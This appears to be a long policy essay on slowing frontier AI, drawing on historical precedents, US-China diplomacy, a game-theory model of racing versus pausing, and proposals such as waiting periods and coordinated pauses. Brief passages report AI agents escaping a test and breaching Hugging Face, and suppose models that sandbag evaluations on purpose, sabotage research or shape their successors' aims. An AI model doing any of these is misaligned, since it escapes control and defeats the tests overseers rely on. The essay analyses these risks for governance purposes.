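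The court had to convict He Jiankui of practising medicine illegally because China's criminal code did not yet explicitly ban implanting edited embryos. *Regulatory framework of human germline and heritable genome editing in China* (Zou, Li and Tao, 2025) explains that China later added explicit bans to its civil and criminal codes. It also cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries, which found none that allowed the practice and 70 with policies against it. The American barrier is weaker than a permanent law. *The Wrong Way to Make Policy About Heritable Genome Modification* (Darnovsky, 2019) describes it as a clause in the federal spending bill that stops the drug regulator from considering trials of the practice.

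Demand for embryo editing has been low because parents who carry a genetic disease can instead create several embryos by in vitro fertilisation and choose one without it. Undark's *Embryo Editing and the Push for Artificial Inheritance* (2026) cites an analysis of 19 genetic disorders which found that fewer than a dozen US births a year involve couples who would pass the disorder to every embryo. But a biologist at a 2025 meeting in Berkeley argued that the real use for editing is enhancement, such as making children taller or cleverer, and screening embryos is a poorer substitute for that.

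The restraint on gene-edited babies is now under more pressure. At least three start-ups with plans to edit embryos attracted attention in 2025. Two have closed, one over money and the other over a quarrel between its founders, one of whom has since started Origin Genomics. Stein (2026) reports in *Making gene-edited babies is illegal* that the company wants to prove that the benefits of editing out disease outweigh the risks. Editing tools are also becoming more precise. If they become safe, defenders of the ban will lose the safety argument, on which nearly everyone agreed, and will have to rely on moral objections that many people don't share.

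### Biological weapons

President Richard Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969. In 1972 the United States, the Soviet Union and other countries signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which forbids developing, producing or stockpiling such weapons. The convention has no system for checking compliance.

The Soviet government was expanding its own biological weapons programme at the time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Biopreparat* describes how, in 1973, the government set up an organisation that looked like a civilian maker of drugs and vaccines. Biopreparat came to run some forty facilities. About half its staff developed weapons, while the rest worked on cures and antidotes, which made the cover more convincing. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls the programme by far the largest of its kind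 and says it continued at least into the 1990s.

Foreign governments got their first detailed account of the Soviet biological weapons programme from Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, who defected in October 1989, sixteen years after Biopreparat was founded. Ken Alibek, its former deputy director, defected in 1992. The two men could describe only part of the programme. Zilinskas writes that the larger, military part remained strictly secret.

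The treaty has a better record if judged by whether anyone used the weapons. *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences* (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025) counts 188 member states and reports no documented case in 50 years of one state attacking another with a biological agent. Revulsion probably helped, but germs are also awkward weapons because they act slowly and can infect the attacker's own side, and nuclear powers already had a better deterrent.

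A ban on using biological weapons is worth having even when a ban on developing them fails, because a stored germ does no harm unless somebody releases it or it escapes. A ban on use would offer little protection from AI if the danger is that a system escapes its developers, because a secret programme could cause the disaster before anyone decided to use what it had built. OpenAI's models, for example, breached Hugging Face during a test.

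### Nuclear weapons

Many governments wanted nuclear weapons for security and prestige. In 1963 President John F. Kennedy worried that 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s, but only nine have them today.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, lets five countries keep their nuclear weapons. All other members promise not to acquire any, in exchange for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the five to negotiate disarmament. Inspectors check that members don't divert civilian material to bombs. They can do this because a bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and making either takes large plants and specialised equipment that few countries sell. Many countries that gave up the bomb could also rely on a nuclear-armed ally for protection instead.

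The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop every government from seeking nuclear weapons. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined. While a member, Iraq ran a secret weapons programme that inspectors uncovered after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

This is still the most impressive of the five cases, because the motive to build the weapons was so strong and because we can count the failures as well as the successes. Maas estimates that states undertook or considered about 31 to 38 nuclear weapons programmes. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, so between 71 and 76 percent of those programmes ended without a lasting arsenal. Some had barely begun, and the treaty was not responsible for ending all the others, but so many would not have ended if the technology were impossible to resist.

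The treaty did much less to slow the countries in the lead. The American arsenal peaked in the late 1960s, before the treaty took effect, but the Soviet one kept growing until the mid-1980s, when the world had about 70,000 warheads. The treaty is therefore a good precedent for limiting how many countries have a dangerous technology, but a poor one for slowing the leaders. American decisions not to pursue nuclear-powered cruise missiles and some space-based missile defences are better evidence that leaders can be slowed. Maas attributes those decisions to treaty commitments and concern about the risks.

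### Civilian nuclear power

Utilities and governments once expected nuclear plants to supply much of the world's electricity. Construction slowed without a treaty, as licensing rules became stricter, opponents delayed projects in court, and accidents at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Chernobyl in 1986 increased public opposition. Delays were expensive because a plant earns nothing until it is finished. After 1978, American utilities ordered no new reactors for three decades, and the first of the later orders to be completed began commercial operation in Georgia in 2023. Italians voted against nuclear power in a 1987 referendum, and Germany decided in 2011 to close its plants.

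Regulation was only one of the things that held back nuclear power. Demand for electricity grew more slowly than utilities had forecast, and coal and later cheap gas offered alternatives. France, whose government was determined to build, still got most of its electricity from reactors. The case shows that ordinary rules, with no world authority behind them, can hold back a large industry for decades if its profits are already uncertain.

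A commenter on the forum post *muddling along is more likely than dystopia* objects that AI becomes profitable sooner than nuclear power did. A company can train and release a model within a year and may break even a few years later, whereas a reactor's profits were a decade off. Politicians who restrict AI therefore have to take away profits that investors can already see.

### When restraint cost lives

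Holding back nuclear power caused harm because people burned more coal and breathed the smoke. AI Impacts estimates the loss at 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year, along with $1 billion to $10 billion.

Medicine provides a clearer example. From the 1970s to the 2000s, the US Food and Drug Administration banned human trials of vaccines against strep A, a bacterium that causes sore throats and fatal heart disease. It did so because some children in an earlier trial had developed rheumatic fever after vaccination. But Grace notes that strep A was killing 500,000 people a year worldwide. Researchers might have failed to develop a vaccine even without the ban, and they still had no licensed one many years after it ended, so the ban did not cause all those deaths. If it delayed by ten years a vaccine that would have prevented a fifth of strep A deaths, it led to a million deaths.

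The NIH's rules on recombinant DNA included a procedure for changing them, and officials loosened them within about three years. The strep A ban stayed in place for decades after the trial that prompted it. Regulators have little reason to reopen such a rule, because the public blames them when a vaccine injures a volunteer but not when patients die without one. AI Impacts sees the same bias in the ethics boards that resist challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to get results sooner. It estimates that between 100,000 and a million people died in the COVID-19 pandemic because such trials weren't run.

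Some advocates of a ban on superintelligence accept this. In *Can a technology really be stopped?*, a page on their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares write that the Food and Drug Administration kills far more people by delaying drugs than it saves. They think it would be absurd for humanity to hold back medicine, housing and energy but not the one technology that could kill everyone. Their opponents can instead conclude that governments are able to stop a technology but are bad at choosing which one to stop.

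### How AI compares

Five features made restraint easier in these cases. The table gives a rough judgement of how far each was present, with recombinant DNA assessed as it stood in 1974.

| Feature | Recombinant DNA | Cloned or edited children | Biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | Nuclear power | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Few suppliers | Partly | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
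| Visible activity | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly |
| Weak profit or military motive | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly | No |
| Moral revulsion | No | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Available substitutes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly |

AI is easiest to restrain through its suppliers, since only a few companies can train frontier models or make the chips they need. AI development is only partly visible. A large data centre is hard to hide, but an inspector looking at the building can't tell whether the chips inside are training a new model or answering customers' questions. Research on better methods needs no special building.

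AI is a very poor candidate for restraint when judged by motive, because both companies and armed forces want it. Maas adds that governments found it easier to abandon projects that needed many years of work before they produced anything useful. In AI, by contrast, each model earns money that helps pay for the next.

The Statement on Superintelligence and Pope Leo's encyclical show that some people feel moral revulsion, but more at imagined future systems than at the chatbots people already use. Superintelligence has substitutes for some purposes. A hospital may be able to use specialised AI to find new drugs without anyone building a superintelligence, and Yudkowsky and Soares would allow this under supervision. But a general who fears that a rival will have superintelligence has no obvious substitute.

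By these scores, frontier AI most closely resembles nuclear weapons, because both have few suppliers and governments have a powerful motive to acquire them. Cloning is a poor guide to AI because it stayed rare without a treaty only because so few people wanted it. Where governments badly wanted the technology, the Soviet Union broke a promise that wasn't backed by inspections, while inspections, export controls and allied protection kept most countries from building a nuclear bomb. AI is harder to control than nuclear weapons in one way, since a thief can copy a stolen model without limit but can't copy stolen plutonium.

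## Is it already too late to limit AI?

Nuclear controls did most to restrain countries that had not yet built a bomb. Many people think AI is already past the equivalent stage, because capable models exist, investors have committed their money and China is competing. "Too late" can mean any of four things: that nobody can recall existing models, stop their abilities from spreading, slow the frontier, or prevent recursive self-improvement. Someone can accept one of these claims and reject the rest. A model that a million people have downloaded can't be recalled, but it doesn't give any of them the means to train a better one.

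### Recalling existing models

A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own computers. Customers use the model over the internet and have no copy of it, so they all lose access when the company switches it off.

The developer of an open-weight model instead publishes its weights, the numbers that training produced, for anyone to download. Nobody can then find and delete every copy. The best open-weight models are Chinese and only months behind the best models of any kind, so it is too late to withdraw most of AI's recent capabilities. A government could still forbid cloud companies to run a dangerous open-weight model. That would stop most casual users, but not a criminal group with its own chips.

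People can also make a released model more dangerous by training it further or giving it better tools. Defenders can study the same model and prepare for what it can do, but they can't assume it will disappear. The decision about the next release matters more because a government can't reverse it.

### Stopping capabilities from spreading

AI is also becoming cheaper to use. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1,000 today would cost about $77 in a year and less than 50 cents in three. Some costs have fallen much faster. The cost of scoring 75 percent on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents within 18 months.

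A high price therefore prevents misuse only briefly. But Epoch's figure is for the cost of using models, and a group that can easily pay for a million answers may still be unable to afford to train a new frontier model.

Capabilities also spread through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The developer can then skip much of the trial and error that the stronger model's owner has already paid for. In September 2026 the FBI and two other US security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to distil American models, including Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that many AI companies use the technique, according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

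The effect of a slowdown depends heavily on how much Chinese developers rely on distillation. If the leading companies stopped, a follower that only copied them would catch up and then stop too, while one that did its own research would overtake them. In November, Reuters quoted an unnamed US official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told the agency that it was one factor among several. If they are right, American restraint would slow Chinese progress somewhat but not stop it.

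It is probably too late to stop the capabilities of existing frontier models from spreading eventually. Governments and companies can still delay the spread, for example by guarding weights against theft and blocking accounts that seem to be distilling a model. Suppose a new model can find weaknesses in hospital software, and a free model can do the same six months later. Hospitals have those six months to make repairs, and guarding the first model better might give them a year. Slower frontier development would also help, because nobody can copy an ability that no model has yet.

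### Slowing the frontier

The few companies at the frontier depend on a short supply chain. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest patterns. The largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so they need new power lines and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph. Governments could interrupt this chain at several points, as the United States has done to China for years.

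American export controls show how much such pressure can achieve. The most advanced AI chip that China may buy is Nvidia's second-tier H200, and only with a licence. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) that China has ordered few H200s while it tries to build its own chips, which he thinks are "probably many years behind".

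Restricted chips have also reached China despite the controls. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports an estimate by the chip research firm SemiAnalysis that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips got there. If each chip and its cooling use about 1.5 kilowatts, that is roughly a million chips. Chinese companies could also legally rent time on chips they were not allowed to buy, according to TechSpot's *US closes the AI chip loophole that let China rent Nvidia hardware*.

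In mid-November 2026 the US Commerce Department moved to close this gap. Its new rule treats remote access to powerful chips as an export, and companies have until February 17, 2027 to get a licence or cut it off. CyberScoop's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) adds that sales to five more countries now need a licence. SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of delayed or cancelled cloud business since the rule. It thinks Chinese laboratories may train their models at home and run them overseas.

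Bessent has an obvious interest in praising the policy. Even if China's chips are many years behind, its best models are only months behind, and ABC News notes that some measures put them level with American ones. Distillation, rented chips and more efficient methods have made up much of the difference. Chip controls are therefore a poor way to hold back one determined country. They also give that country a reason to build a supply chain that nobody else can interrupt, which would make a later agreement harder to enforce. The evidence is more encouraging for slowing every frontier developer at once, because the leading American companies use the same few suppliers and have no foreign government helping them evade the rules.

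Money is a bigger obstacle to slowing AI than technology. Axios reports that roughly 40 percent of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, and that a record one-third of American wealth is in those shares. If a slowdown cut their value by a quarter, the whole market would fall by about 10 percent, and many voters would see the loss in their pensions. Companies could keep selling their present models and would save some of the cost of training new ones, so their profits might fall less than their share prices. But a slowdown becomes politically harder with every new data centre that investors pay for. It is not too late to slow frontier development, but it is harder than it was two years ago and will probably be harder still in another two.

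### Preventing recursive self-improvement

AI already helps build its successors, and nobody is likely to reverse that. On June 4, 2026, according to Axios, Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's internal code. Anthropic also warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its successors without meaningful human oversight, and it became the first frontier company to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.

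An AI that writes most of the code does not yet run the whole process. People at OpenAI still choose the research priorities and decide when to scale up, so a government could require that people keep making these decisions. It may not have long to do so, because OpenAI's target date for an automated AI researcher is about 15 months away, and legislators can easily take that long to pass a law and set up an office to enforce it.

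Recursive self-improvement is also harder to detect than a new data centre or a product launch. A company can automate its research on chips it already owns without telling anyone, and rules about exports and public releases do not affect this work. For now, only a few companies have both the models and the computing power to try it, so inspectors would know where to look. As methods improve and costs fall, more developers will be able to try. Preventing it permanently would be far harder than delaying it at the leading companies for a few years.

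### The prisoner's dilemma

Slowing the leaders is technically possible, but each may still refuse to go first. Axios describes the slowdown as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both race than if both hold back.

If Washington expects Beijing to pause, it can race and win, and if it expects Beijing to race, it has to race to avoid losing. Beijing reasons the same way, so both race, even though both would have preferred a joint pause. A promise to pause doesn't help, because each side gains by breaking it.

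The American Enterprise Institute argued against the Statement on Superintelligence, saying that if the United States stopped alone, it would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba, had recently announced a plan for superintelligence backed by more than $53 billion.

### The trust dilemma

Others think the race is a problem of trust. The traditional illustration is a stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, but either can catch a hare alone. Each would rather have a share of the stag than a hare, so neither gains by deserting a partner who stays. But a hunter who doesn't trust the other to stay will go after a hare.

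Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) that a race to build superintelligence makes war between great powers and a loss of control more likely, so a rational state would prefer mutual restraint. John Strand, who owns a security company, similarly told TechRadar in September that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

The two views differ over what a government would do if it were certain that its rival had stopped. In a prisoner's dilemma it would race and win, whereas in a trust dilemma it would stop too, because winning a race to an uncontrollable machine is worse than having no race. Inspections and reassurance can solve a trust dilemma, but a prisoner's dilemma also requires penalties for cheating.

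### When would two states both pause?

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) works out when each view is right. In its model, two states choose whether to race towards superintelligence or pause to make it safe. A state that wins safely gets a payoff of 1 and its rival gets 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. At *W* = 1 the loser gets nothing, and at *W* = 0 it does as well as the winner. If the winner loses control of its system, both states get −*C*. A winner that raced has a 15 percent chance of losing control, while one that paused has none.

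The chance of winning depends on the capability gap Δ and the uncertainty σ. If both states make the same choice, the one in front wins with probability

1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)).

A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ). If σ is 0.1, a value Roussel and colleagues use, the odds rise by a factor of about 4.5. If the two states are otherwise equal, racing raises the racer's chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent.

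The table uses their formulas to give one state's expected payoff against an equal rival when the winner takes everything.

| Choices | Losing control is as bad as winning is good (*C* = 1) | Losing control is five times as bad (*C* = 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| This state races, its rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.08 |
| This state pauses, its rival races | 0.06 | −0.43 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.33 |

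At *C* = 1 this is a prisoner's dilemma. A state that races gets 0.57 instead of 0.50 if its rival pauses, and 0.28 instead of 0.06 if its rival races. At *C* = 5 it is a trust dilemma. The state does much better by pausing if its rival pauses, but it should still race if its rival races.

A mutual pause is stable when neither state would gain by breaking it alone. For each state this requires

*C* ≥ (*W*/0.15)(1 − e^(−0.15/σ))*q* − 1,

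where *q* is the chance that its rival would win if both made the same choice. For equal states with *W* = 1 and σ = 0.1, the threshold is about 1.6. Another formula gives the point at which a state should pause even if its rival races, which is about 8.9. Roussel and colleagues divide the possibilities into four "worlds":

- *Preemption*: both states race, and no other outcome is stable. Equal states are in this world when *C* is below 1.6.
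- *Trust*: both racing and both pausing are stable, so the result depends on what each expects of the other. For equal states, *C* is between 1.6 and 8.9.
- *Safe Harmony*: both states pause. For equal states, *C* is above 8.9.
- *Subversion*: the leader pauses and the laggard races to overtake it. This happens only when one state is ahead.

In the Trust world, greater fear of losing control makes up for a lack of trust. At *C* = 2, a state should pause only if it is at least 79 percent sure that its rival will. At *C* = 5, it needs to be only about 20 percent sure. Two governments that both greatly fear losing control can therefore cooperate even if they are quite suspicious of each other.

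A lead makes cooperation harder in one respect. Suppose the leader would win 88 percent of the time if both sides made the same choice. The laggard could raise its chance of winning from 12 to 38 percent by racing while the leader paused, so it would keep to a mutual pause only if *C* was above about 3.6. The leader has so little to gain by racing that, once *C* passes about 1.4, it should pause whatever the laggard does. Between these two values, only the leader pauses. An American policy of widening the lead over China could therefore make the United States more willing to slow down and China less willing to join in.

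Sharing the benefits would make a stable pause more likely. If the loser could expect 30 percent of what the winner got, the threshold for equal states would fall from 1.6 to about 0.8. It would fall by about the same amount if σ doubled to 0.2, because racing would then bring less of an advantage. A stable pause is therefore most likely when governments fear losing control, expect to share in a rival's success and doubt that they would win by racing.

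### Weak points in the model

The most serious problem is how the model defines a pause. In its formulas, when both states pause, one of them still builds superintelligence, without any risk. That is closer to careful development than to a moratorium. If a mutual pause instead meant that nobody built it, and a state that broke the pause was certain to win, the results would depend on how content each government was with the present, which the model leaves out. If governments considered the present halfway between winning and losing, the threshold for equal states would rise from 1.6 to about 2.3. If they were nearly as happy with the present as with victory, they would hardly need to fear losing control in order to keep the pause.

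The 15 percent risk is also uncertain. Roussel and colleagues base it on surveys in which researchers judged the overall danger from advanced AI, but the figure in the model should be the extra danger from racing instead of taking more care. With a risk of 5 percent, the threshold for equal states is about 2.9, and with 30 percent it is about 0.6. These figures also assume that a riskier sprint is a faster one, but a reckless company might take the extra risk and gain no speed.

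Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their formulas one of the states always builds it, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins. If superintelligence might be impossible, or decades away, racing would be less attractive than it is in the model.

They acknowledge several other simplifications. There are only two states, each moves only once, and neither can choose a middle course of continuing with more care. This is what Amodei means by pacing, and they expect it might be rational in a narrow range of circumstances. Repeated moves could also help, since a state that caught its rival cheating could start racing again. This threat would be weak if recursive self-improvement let the cheater win within weeks.

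The model also uses the same *C* for both governments. In reality, the stability of a pause depends on the less worried government. Trump calls the danger a hoax, which suggests either a *C* close to zero or a belief that racing carries no risk. In either case, the model predicts that the United States will race.

Roussel and colleagues cite open letters, opinion polls, the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in Britain and President Joe Biden's AI safety order that year as evidence that governments are becoming more worried. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025 and most of the polls and institutions are Western. Two of the seven authors also belong to the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter and the Statement on Superintelligence. Anyone can check the mathematics, though, and it does refute the claim that self-interest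 must always lead states to race. It doesn't show whether today's governments are frightened enough to stop, and Roussel and colleagues admit that the room for a moratorium currently looks limited.

### China's answer to the calls for pacing

In his September essay, Amodei accepted that slowing AI worldwide would require cooperation with China. He also warned that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", and asked Washington to stop selling China powerful chips and the equipment to make them.

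The Chinese response was mostly about the second part. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", paraphrased as "Cold War tactic" in the headline of The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI* (2026). It said the talk of safety hid an attempt to contain China. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that fearmongering and confrontation would disrupt AI governance and serve nobody's interest. The Commerce Ministry called the essay further proof that the United States wants "technological hegemony in AI".

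Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, points out that the ministry was treating a chief executive's blog post as White House policy. Liu Shaoshan, one of the researchers the Global Times interviewed, offered a reason, arguing that an AI company becomes "strategic infrastructure" once people say that AI will settle national security and the future of civilisation. Another, Xiang Ligang, complained that Amodei wanted China's help with pacing while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models.

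These objections are partly self-serving, since China also wants its companies to win customers. But the complaint about the lead matches the Subversion world, in which the laggard has the least reason to join a pause. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told the Associated Press that Beijing's obvious question is what cooperation on frontier safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to frontier computing power. Amodei could answer that an agreement among equals is riskier, because a close race tempts both sides to cut corners. Roussel and colleagues' model supports him on that point as well. As a compromise, the United States could offer China chips or a share of the benefits in exchange for restraint that inspectors could check, but it would give up part of its lead before knowing whether China would comply.

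Beijing may still accept some limits. Xi Jinping has called for a global framework for governing AI, and the head of the Ministry of State Security wants a system for managing AI's security risks sooner. But China has not offered to slow its own companies. Trump, who told reporters that "whoever wins AI, wins", has refused to slow American ones because he fears China would catch up.

### The hotline for AI incidents

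The two governments have found it easier to agree on warning each other. On September 20, 2026, Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a way for each country to notify the other of AI incidents that could affect national security. Sedensky (2026), in *Bessent*, reports that he made the announcement after talks in New York with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, notes that the negotiators left out chip controls. This omission probably made agreement easier, but it also set aside the issue that most divides the two governments on pacing.

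Trump and Xi approved the channel at their Washington summit later that week and planned a further dialogue on AI for November. They could not agree on a name for the technology. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes a White House statement about "Super Intelligence (SI)", the term Trump prefers, and a Chinese statement about AI.

By mid-November, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents they would report or what should happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Christopher LaRoche warned in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical accident for an attack. If American AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese bank, much as OpenAI's agents broke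 into Hugging Face, a prompt call might prevent retaliation, but only if the person who answered had reason to believe the caller.

A hotline could make a later slowdown more likely, even though it wouldn't slow anything down itself. Honest reports of accidents would give both governments better evidence about the danger and some practice in believing each other. But in an earlier model of the race, Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman found that knowing too much about a rival's progress can increase the danger, since a state that learns it is slightly behind may cut corners to catch up. The hotline would therefore be safest if it carried details of what went wrong and little about the model's capabilities. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, likewise expects cooperation to begin with limited exchanges that reveal nothing sensitive.

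When Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, while Xi asked for coordination on safety and said the technology should stay under human control (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). According to Bessent, they agreed that a human should be involved in any decision to begin a major military operation. This restricts how armed forces may use AI, but not how fast either country may develop it. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, a few weeks before their trade truce expires on January 10 (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

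## What forms could a deliberate slowdown take?

An incident hotline does not limit how fast either government develops AI. Slowing development requires a rule, and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that nobody knows what "pacing" would mean as a rule. Leicht expects governments to try it before long anyway, perhaps in alarm after another accident, and fears that they will adopt a flawed version because no better one is ready.

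A workable rule must specify what companies may not do, when the restriction begins, and who checks compliance. Whoever writes it must also assume that some companies will look for a way around it. Proposals so far range from a two-week wait to a treaty that would ban most large training runs worldwide.

### Waiting periods and capability thresholds

In his September essay, Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier company would admit embedded evaluators, who are outside safety assessors with access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government support where the law makes such agreements difficult. Democratic governments would try to reach an understanding with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks these steps could overlap, but he considers the evaluators essential for verifying any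 promise to slow down. The evaluators would examine the training process as well as the finished model, and would report incidents. He compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks.

On November 30, Amodei followed this with an outline for a US law based on five principles:

1. *Risk assessment.* A company would assess the risks each time it began to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
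2. *Testing and auditing.* Government agencies or licensed outside organisations would test frontier models. The government could block a release, a training run or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk.
3. *Embedded evaluators.* Every frontier company would have to admit them.
4. *A speed limit on recursive self-improvement.* After training a significantly more capable model, a company would wait 60 to 90 days before using it to improve future models. A qualified agency could make the wait much longer.
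5. *Pacing the frontier.* Congress would restrict either the computing power that goes into AI research or the models that companies may train and deploy.

The law would set a minimum that states could exceed in most areas. Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as insisting that a company should remain liable for harm it causes through carelessness, even if it has complied with every rule.

The waiting period slows a company by making it do its research with an older model. Suppose each new model makes research 50% faster than the one before. During a 60-day wait, researchers using the old model do work that would take 40 days with the new one, so they lose 20 days. Over six generations of models, they would lose 120 days.

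A much more detailed forecasting model gives a similar result. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate when artificial superintelligence (ASI) would arrive. A 60-day wait delayed it by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. They conclude that Amodei's proposals would not gain the extra year or two he hopes for. The effect is small because the previous AI model is only slightly worse than the new one, though any such forecast is very uncertain.

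A company could also weaken the rule by dividing a large improvement into many small ones, none of which made a model "significantly" more capable. The AI Futures Project's estimates assume that the wait would apply to every small improvement, which Lifland calls generous. If the rule covered only a company's use of its own models, two rivals could get around it by selling each other access to their newest models. An agency could prevent this by applying the wait to anyone doing frontier AI research.

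Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) suggest a stricter version in *How to pace the US frontier*, under which companies could use only models that finished training perhaps nine months earlier. They see a safety benefit beyond the delay, because a laboratory would start using a model capable of sabotaging research, or of shaping its successor to share its own aims, only after people had had about nine months to study it.

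Waiting periods cost a company fairly little because it can sell a new model during the wait. Unlike the fifth principle, they treat well-behaved and dangerous models alike.

CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) reports that Amodei would accept a limit on computing power but prefers to stop companies from training and deploying new models until they have developed matching safeguards. He thinks the safeguard requirement gives companies a reason to build safer technology. A company that finished its safeguards early could train its next model early, whereas a limit on computing power would hold back careful and careless companies equally. The federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause was necessary, if Congress gave it the power.

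Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, have similarly proposed that AI companies agree on limits to how intelligent superintelligence becomes, with safeguards in place before each increase, according to Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026).

Capability thresholds are only as reliable as the tests used to measure capability. A company could adjust a model until it scored just below the threshold, and a capable model might recognise a test and do badly on purpose. Somebody also has to decide how much safety is enough. Lifland and colleagues give the example of a rule that companies must cause less than 1 percent existential risk a month. Over a year, that would allow a risk of about 11 percent, and nobody can yet measure such risks to within a few percentage points. Lifland and colleagues consider a limit on risk the ideal rule for a competent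 government, but warn that it is less robust than the other rules if officials are incompetent or malicious, because the assessments are so subjective.

### Anthropic's own steps

Anthropic has started to follow a weaker version of these rules. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though its safety and security researchers may use it immediately. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026) contrasts this with the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends for everyone, and attributes the difference to pressure from investors to keep up in the race. Häggström supposes that six more generations of Claude models would follow once recursive self-improvement takes off, in which case the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

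Anthropic has also postponed pretraining its next generation of models from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Amodei says no incident prompted the delay, and Anthropic will extend it if its safety and security work has not progressed enough by then. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. That seems fair as a measure of what Anthropic might lose to a competitor, but Lifland estimates that such a delay holds back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days.

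Moving staff may have a larger effect, since researchers who are securing a model are not making it more capable. Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical employees from its main capability teams to alignment, security and safeguards, and it is now moving more than 100 others, including several of the most senior people working on capability. The company has found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

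Anthropic has paused the general release of new frontier models until it improves its misuse classifiers, programs that detect attempts to use a model for harm. It limited its employees' use of one frontier model while it strengthened monitoring. METR, the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture now have evaluators inside the company.

These measures are expensive for Anthropic, which makes them more credible than an essay. But Parekh (2026) notes in the newsletter post *AI* that Amodei describes them as experiments. No regulator can make the company continue them if a rival takes the lead, though the evaluators could tell the public if it stopped.

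### Pauses triggered by dangerous test results

A company that stops work alone after finding something alarming in its own model loses ground to its rivals, so it has a reason not to look very hard. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett of the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation, proposes that companies all stop together to remove that reason.

Under one proposed scheme for coordinated pausing, developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails a set of tests, its developer pauses certain research and notifies the others, who pause related work. The developers analyse the new danger and put precautions in place, and each resumes once it meets agreed safety thresholds. OpenAI's two-week halt after the Hugging Face breach was a similar pause, but no agreement obliged its competitors to stop too.

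Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to enforce such a pause. Companies could take part voluntarily under public pressure, or sign a contract. They could all hire the same auditor, who would test their models and tell them when to stop. Or a government could require the tests and the pauses by law. A contract or a shared auditor gives companies more confidence in each other than a promise alone, but competitors who agree to stop work may violate antitrust law.

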